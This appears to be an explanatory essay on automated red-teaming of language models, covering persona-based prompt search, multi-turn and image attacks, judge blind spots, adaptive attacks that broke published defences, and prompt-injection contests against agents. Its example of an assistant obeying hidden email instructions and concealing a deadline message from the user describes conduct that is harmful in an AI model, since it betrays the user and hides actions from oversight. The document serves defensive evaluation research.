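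Contests in which people attack AI agents have found similar patterns. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks transferred widely between models, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Attacks discovered on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, which collected 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. A developer therefore can't substitute a model that is easier to attack for the one that will be released, at least for diagnosis.

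### Adding a persona

One way to look for a blind spot is to add a kind of variation that the grid lacks and see whether the search finds more. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *PersonaTeaming* with personas, short descriptions of imaginary people. They ran RainbowPlus as usual but also told the mutator to rewrite each prompt as a particular person might. The personas included experts in red-teaming, such as a political strategist and a "historical revisionist", and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In two further versions, a language model invented a persona to suit each prompt.

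GPT-4o was the mutator, target and judge, and each version produced 2,000 prompts. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six targets from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families in a follow-up with the same main title. The diversity score is one minus self-BLEU, so a higher score means more varied wording.

| Version | Success rate, GPT-4o | Iterations with a success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success rate, six models |
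|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus | 11% | 44% | 0.61 | 15% |
| With political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 | 21% |
| With historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 | 26% |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 | 14% |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 | 13% |
| With invented experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 | 22% |
| With invented users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 | 16% |

The improvement of up to 144.1% reported in the 2025 abstract is the gain from the historical revisionist persona on GPT-4o. Across six models, the same persona's gain was 68%. These gains are weaker evidence of a missing feature than they seem, because RainbowPlus already had an attack style based on historical scenarios. The words that most distinguished RainbowPlus's successful prompts from its failures included "historical", "era" and "prohibition". The persona seems to have shifted more of the search toward a style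 that was already working, which would also explain why the prompts became less varied.

The invented experts are better evidence. They doubled the success rate on GPT-4o without reducing diversity, and raised it by 46% on the six models. But on GPT-4o, the share of iterations with at least one success rose only from 44% to 47%. Each iteration works on one combination of category and style, so most of the extra successes came from combinations that were already producing some. The search had missed these failures even though the grid covered them.

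Personas were no substitute for the grid's own instructions. When Deng and colleagues used only invented expert personas, the success rate on GPT-4o was 16%, compared with 23% when they combined these personas with the grid's instructions. With only invented user personas, it was 8%, lower than for plain RainbowPlus.

The follow-up argues that a persona differs from an ordinary axis. A category such as "misspellings" specifies one property, whereas a persona requires the mutator to generate a tone, motive, situation and pretext that fit together. This makes personas a rich source of new prompts but also hard to map, since two prompts from the same persona may have little in common.

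### Conversations and images

Rainbow Teaming sends the target a single message, so its archive can't contain a failure that takes several messages to produce. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, looked for such failures in models that help with programming. Their system has a collection of attack strategies for conversations and a planner that probes a model, then chooses the strategies and goals most likely to work on it.

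In one family of attacks, a language model writes five messages in advance, starting from a harmless request and becoming gradually more harmful. Horal and colleagues tried two versions, one asking for code and the other for explanations of security topics:

| Target | Code | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 31.5% | 53.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.5% | 44.5% |

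Nova Pro was the easiest of the three models to attack through code and the hardest through explanations. Anyone who tested only one of these output types would rank the models wrongly, which is a reason to make output type a feature. The figures alone don't show how many of the failures a single message could also have caused.

*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its system, from Meta, is unrelated to the archive method Ferret. It searches for effective opening messages, continues each into a three-turn conversation, and can put part of an attack in an image. On Llama Maverick, a Meta model that accepts images, 21.7% of its conversations succeeded. FLIRT, an earlier method that learns from its own successful prompts but sends only one message, succeeded 12.8% of the time with the same text and image strategies.

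When the researchers limited FERRET to one message, its success rate was 13.7%. So about eight of its nine points of advantage over FLIRT came from the extra turns. But extra turns are also extra attempts. Three independent messages that each succeed 13.7% of the time would produce at least one success in

1 − (1 − 0.137)³ ≈ 36%

of cases, which is more than the conversations achieved. By this measure, the developer would have found more failures by sending separate messages.

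Human ratings reverse this conclusion. People judged 27.4% of 1,000 conversations successful, but only 6% of 250 single messages. At that rate, at least one of three independent messages would succeed about 17% of the time, so conversations do seem to reach failures that separate messages miss. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, apparently missed harmful conversations and flagged too many single messages. The 6% figure rests on only 15 successes, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

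This experiment provides little direct evidence about grids because FLIRT has no archive, but it does show that the number of turns matters. A grid could include the number of turns as a feature, although each prompt would then be a conversation and would take several times as much compute to test.

### What the mutator can't write and the judge can't see

A search can find only what its mutator writes. Most chat models have safety training, so a chat model used as the mutator may refuse to write certain prompts or tone them down. The cells for those prompts then look as though the target resists them. Mehrabi and colleagues avoided this by using an attacker trained only to be helpful. Samvelyan and colleagues used an ordinary instruction-following model as the mutator, and nobody measured how often it refused.

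A mutator would also not normally write token-level attacks such as GCG, which add a string of characters that usually looks like nonsense. Samvelyan and colleagues say their method could be adapted to produce such attacks, but they kept to ordinary language because it is easier to interpret and harder to detect. They add that token-level attacks are effective but tend to stop working after small changes to the text.

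Failures in other languages are a simpler case. A mutator that is weak in Finnish, for example, will write poor Finnish prompts, which may make the target seem safer in Finnish than it is.

The judge also limits the search, because an attack it misses never enters the archive. Horal and colleagues tested several language models as judges of harmful explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 was usually right when it labelled an explanation harmful, but it detected only 27% of the harmful ones. Llama 3.3 70B detected 67%. A longer search can make up for random misses, but not for a kind of harm that the judge never detects.

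Agents make this problem worse, since the harm may be in an action rather than the text. Dziemian and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them by marking a message about a contract deadline as read and omitting it from the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary, and so would Rainbow Teaming's judge, which reads only the target's response.

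The contest therefore used two checks. A program checked the agent's actions for the harmful one, and a language model checked whether the final response concealed it. Most of the 41 scenarios required both. A grid search could use the same checks, but it would also need a simulated inbox, code repository or website for the agent to work in, and a place in it where the attacker's text could plausibly appear. Rainbow Teaming's two axes, risk category and attack style, don't describe where the text appears or what the agent does.

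### Adaptive attackers and human attackers

Developers usually test a defence with existing attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

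Three of the 12 defences had trained a model on known attacks, which makes them the closest to fine-tuning on an archive:

| Defence | What it protects against | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | harmful requests | 100% success on HarmBench |
| StruQ | injected instructions | success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | injected instructions to agents | 96% success, up from 2% with a fixed set of attacks |

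Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. They compare this with image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it created new attacks during training, and even then only against that type of attack. This supports repeating attack and training over fine-tuning once. They didn't test a model trained on a quality-diversity archive, whose data might be more varied than that of these three defences. Still, adaptive attacks have often overturned results like the near-zero success rate in Samvelyan and colleagues' replay test, and that team's second search already found many more successes.

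The attack that broke MetaSecAlign was based on MAP-Elites. Its grid sorts attacks by length and by how much they differ from one another. A language model rewrites promising attacks after seeing earlier attempts, their scores and feedback on how the target responded. A search that uses a grid can therefore find these failures. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this search pursued a fixed goal against a particular defence, and it used the grid to preserve several approaches rather than to map the target's weaknesses.

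People still did better than the automated search in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the search. They had the advantage of numbers, because a case counted as a success if any of them managed it. Even so, the result shows that a failure may well exist when a strong search finds none, as was true every time in this subset.

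Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant hidden instructions for agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often with a single attempt.

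Gray Swan, which ran this contest, has held public red-teaming contests since September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that skilled participants could at first break even the best-protected models within about a day, but that the models are now substantially more robust. Fewer people now have the skills to attack them, so developers may find it harder to rely on human red-teamers just as the remaining failures become harder to find.

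In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These tests draw on attacks from the public contests, so they may miss methods that nobody has used there.

Protection also varies widely between developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

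### Extending the grid

The grid could include the missing features, but each new feature multiplies the number of cells while the budget stays the same. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest adding features or categories, or storing several prompts in each cell, and their trivia archive already had a third feature.

Take the earlier estimate of 24,300 candidates per run, spread evenly, against a target that resists 99% of attempts in every cell:

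| Cells | Attempts per cell | Share of cells with a success | Cells with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 243 | 91% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 22% | 217 |
| 10,000 | 2.43 | 2.4% | 241 |

The larger grids contain more than twice as many distinct failures, although a much smaller share of their cells is filled. A developer who wants a wide range of training examples should prefer the grid with 1,000 cells, even though its headline success rate is only 22%. The grid with 10,000 cells adds little, because a run of 24,300 attempts produces only about 243 successes. An empty cell in that grid is also weak evidence that no attack works there, since the search has tried it only two or three times.

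Choosing good features can take less compute than adding cells. If every prompt that works in slang also works with misspellings, the developer could drop one of the two categories and use the space for languages or conversation length. Checking whether prompts transfer between cells could help identify redundant categories.

### Learning the features

Samvelyan and colleagues also suggest discovering features automatically. Several existing methods do this in part. Speciation groups prompts by similarity during the search, and the grid in Nasr and colleagues' attack has an axis for difference that needs no list of categories. In FERRET, the attacker can invent strategies that aren't on the list it receives. None of the experiments with these methods tests whether learned features reveal failures that a good handwritten grid would miss.

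A program that learns features from a collection of prompts can find only the ways in which those prompts differ. If they are all single messages in English, it cannot identify language or number of turns as a feature until someone adds prompts from another source. Features learned from real conversations or contest entries might therefore be more useful than features learned from the search's own output.

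Axes based on embeddings may also be harder to use. A developer can act on knowing that a model fails when a request appeals to authority. A position along an axis of embeddings gives much less guidance, unless someone examines the prompts and works out what they have in common.

### Why a partial map can still be useful

A grid's categories at least make its gaps visible. An unstructured list of 10,000 successful attacks might contain only one idea, reworded 10,000 times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns of this and reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. The contest data could contain similar repetition, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates before counting 8,648 successes, and they found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

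With a grid, a developer can see that a model has failed under eight of ten attack styles and investigate the other two, or notice that the list has no category for conversations. The categories can also help human red-teamers. Deng and colleagues watched 11 professionals red-team a model by hand, then with Rainbow Teaming's categories, and then with personas they wrote themselves. One participant said seeing examples of an attack style helped them understand how to change a prompt, and another wished the categories had been available during the manual phase.

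People have blind spots too. In the same study, participants who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to push toward harmful content than those who invented a character. All the participants were surprised by some of the prompts the system generated from their personas. This suggests that people and a grid search can each prompt ideas the other would miss, but the study is too small to show that they find more together than separately.

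### Estimating how much is still unseen

If a search keeps finding new kinds of failure, there are probably more to come. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, turns this into a number. Sort n successful prompts into kinds, and let f₁ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind is then approximately

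f₁ / n.

Suppose a search finds 200 trivia questions that a model gets wrong. In 120 of them the model names the winner instead of the runner-up, in 50 it gives an outdated answer, and in 20 it mixes up two people with the same surname. The remaining ten mistakes are all of different kinds, so the estimated chance that the next success reveals a new kind of mistake is 10/200, or 5%. If the search continues to 2,000 successes and only four kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimate falls to 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

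This may sound as if the developer has found 99.8% of the model's faults, but the figure refers only to what this search would find next. Let q(k) be the probability that a success from the search is of kind k. The quantity that Good–Turing estimates is

Σ q(k), summed over the kinds not yet seen.

A kind of mistake that the search can't produce has q(k) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. If the search writes only single questions in English, the estimate can approach zero while the model gives wrong answers in Finnish, or abandons a correct answer as soon as the user expresses doubt. Someone who tests either of these may find a new kind of mistake on the first attempt, even though the estimate was correct for the original search.

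Even for that search, the 0.2% figure doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how harmful they are. A single kind could make up that 0.2% of successes, or it could be split among a thousand kinds that are each a thousand times rarer.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures. If every wording counts as its own kind, every success is new and the estimate is 100%. If each grid cell counts as one kind, and every cell has produced at least two successes, the estimate is zero. That would be correct for the cells but would not cover different failures within them.

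The formula assumes independent draws from a process that doesn't change, but a quality-diversity search builds on its earlier successes and moves its effort to weaker cells. A safer method is to repeat the whole search several times with the same settings and treat each run as one draw. Suppose 15 runs each find 20 kinds of failure, for 300 entries in all, and six kinds each appear in only one run. Then about 6/300 = 2% of the kinds found by a sixteenth run should be new. The estimate would not apply to a run with a different mutator, judge or grid, because that would be a different process.
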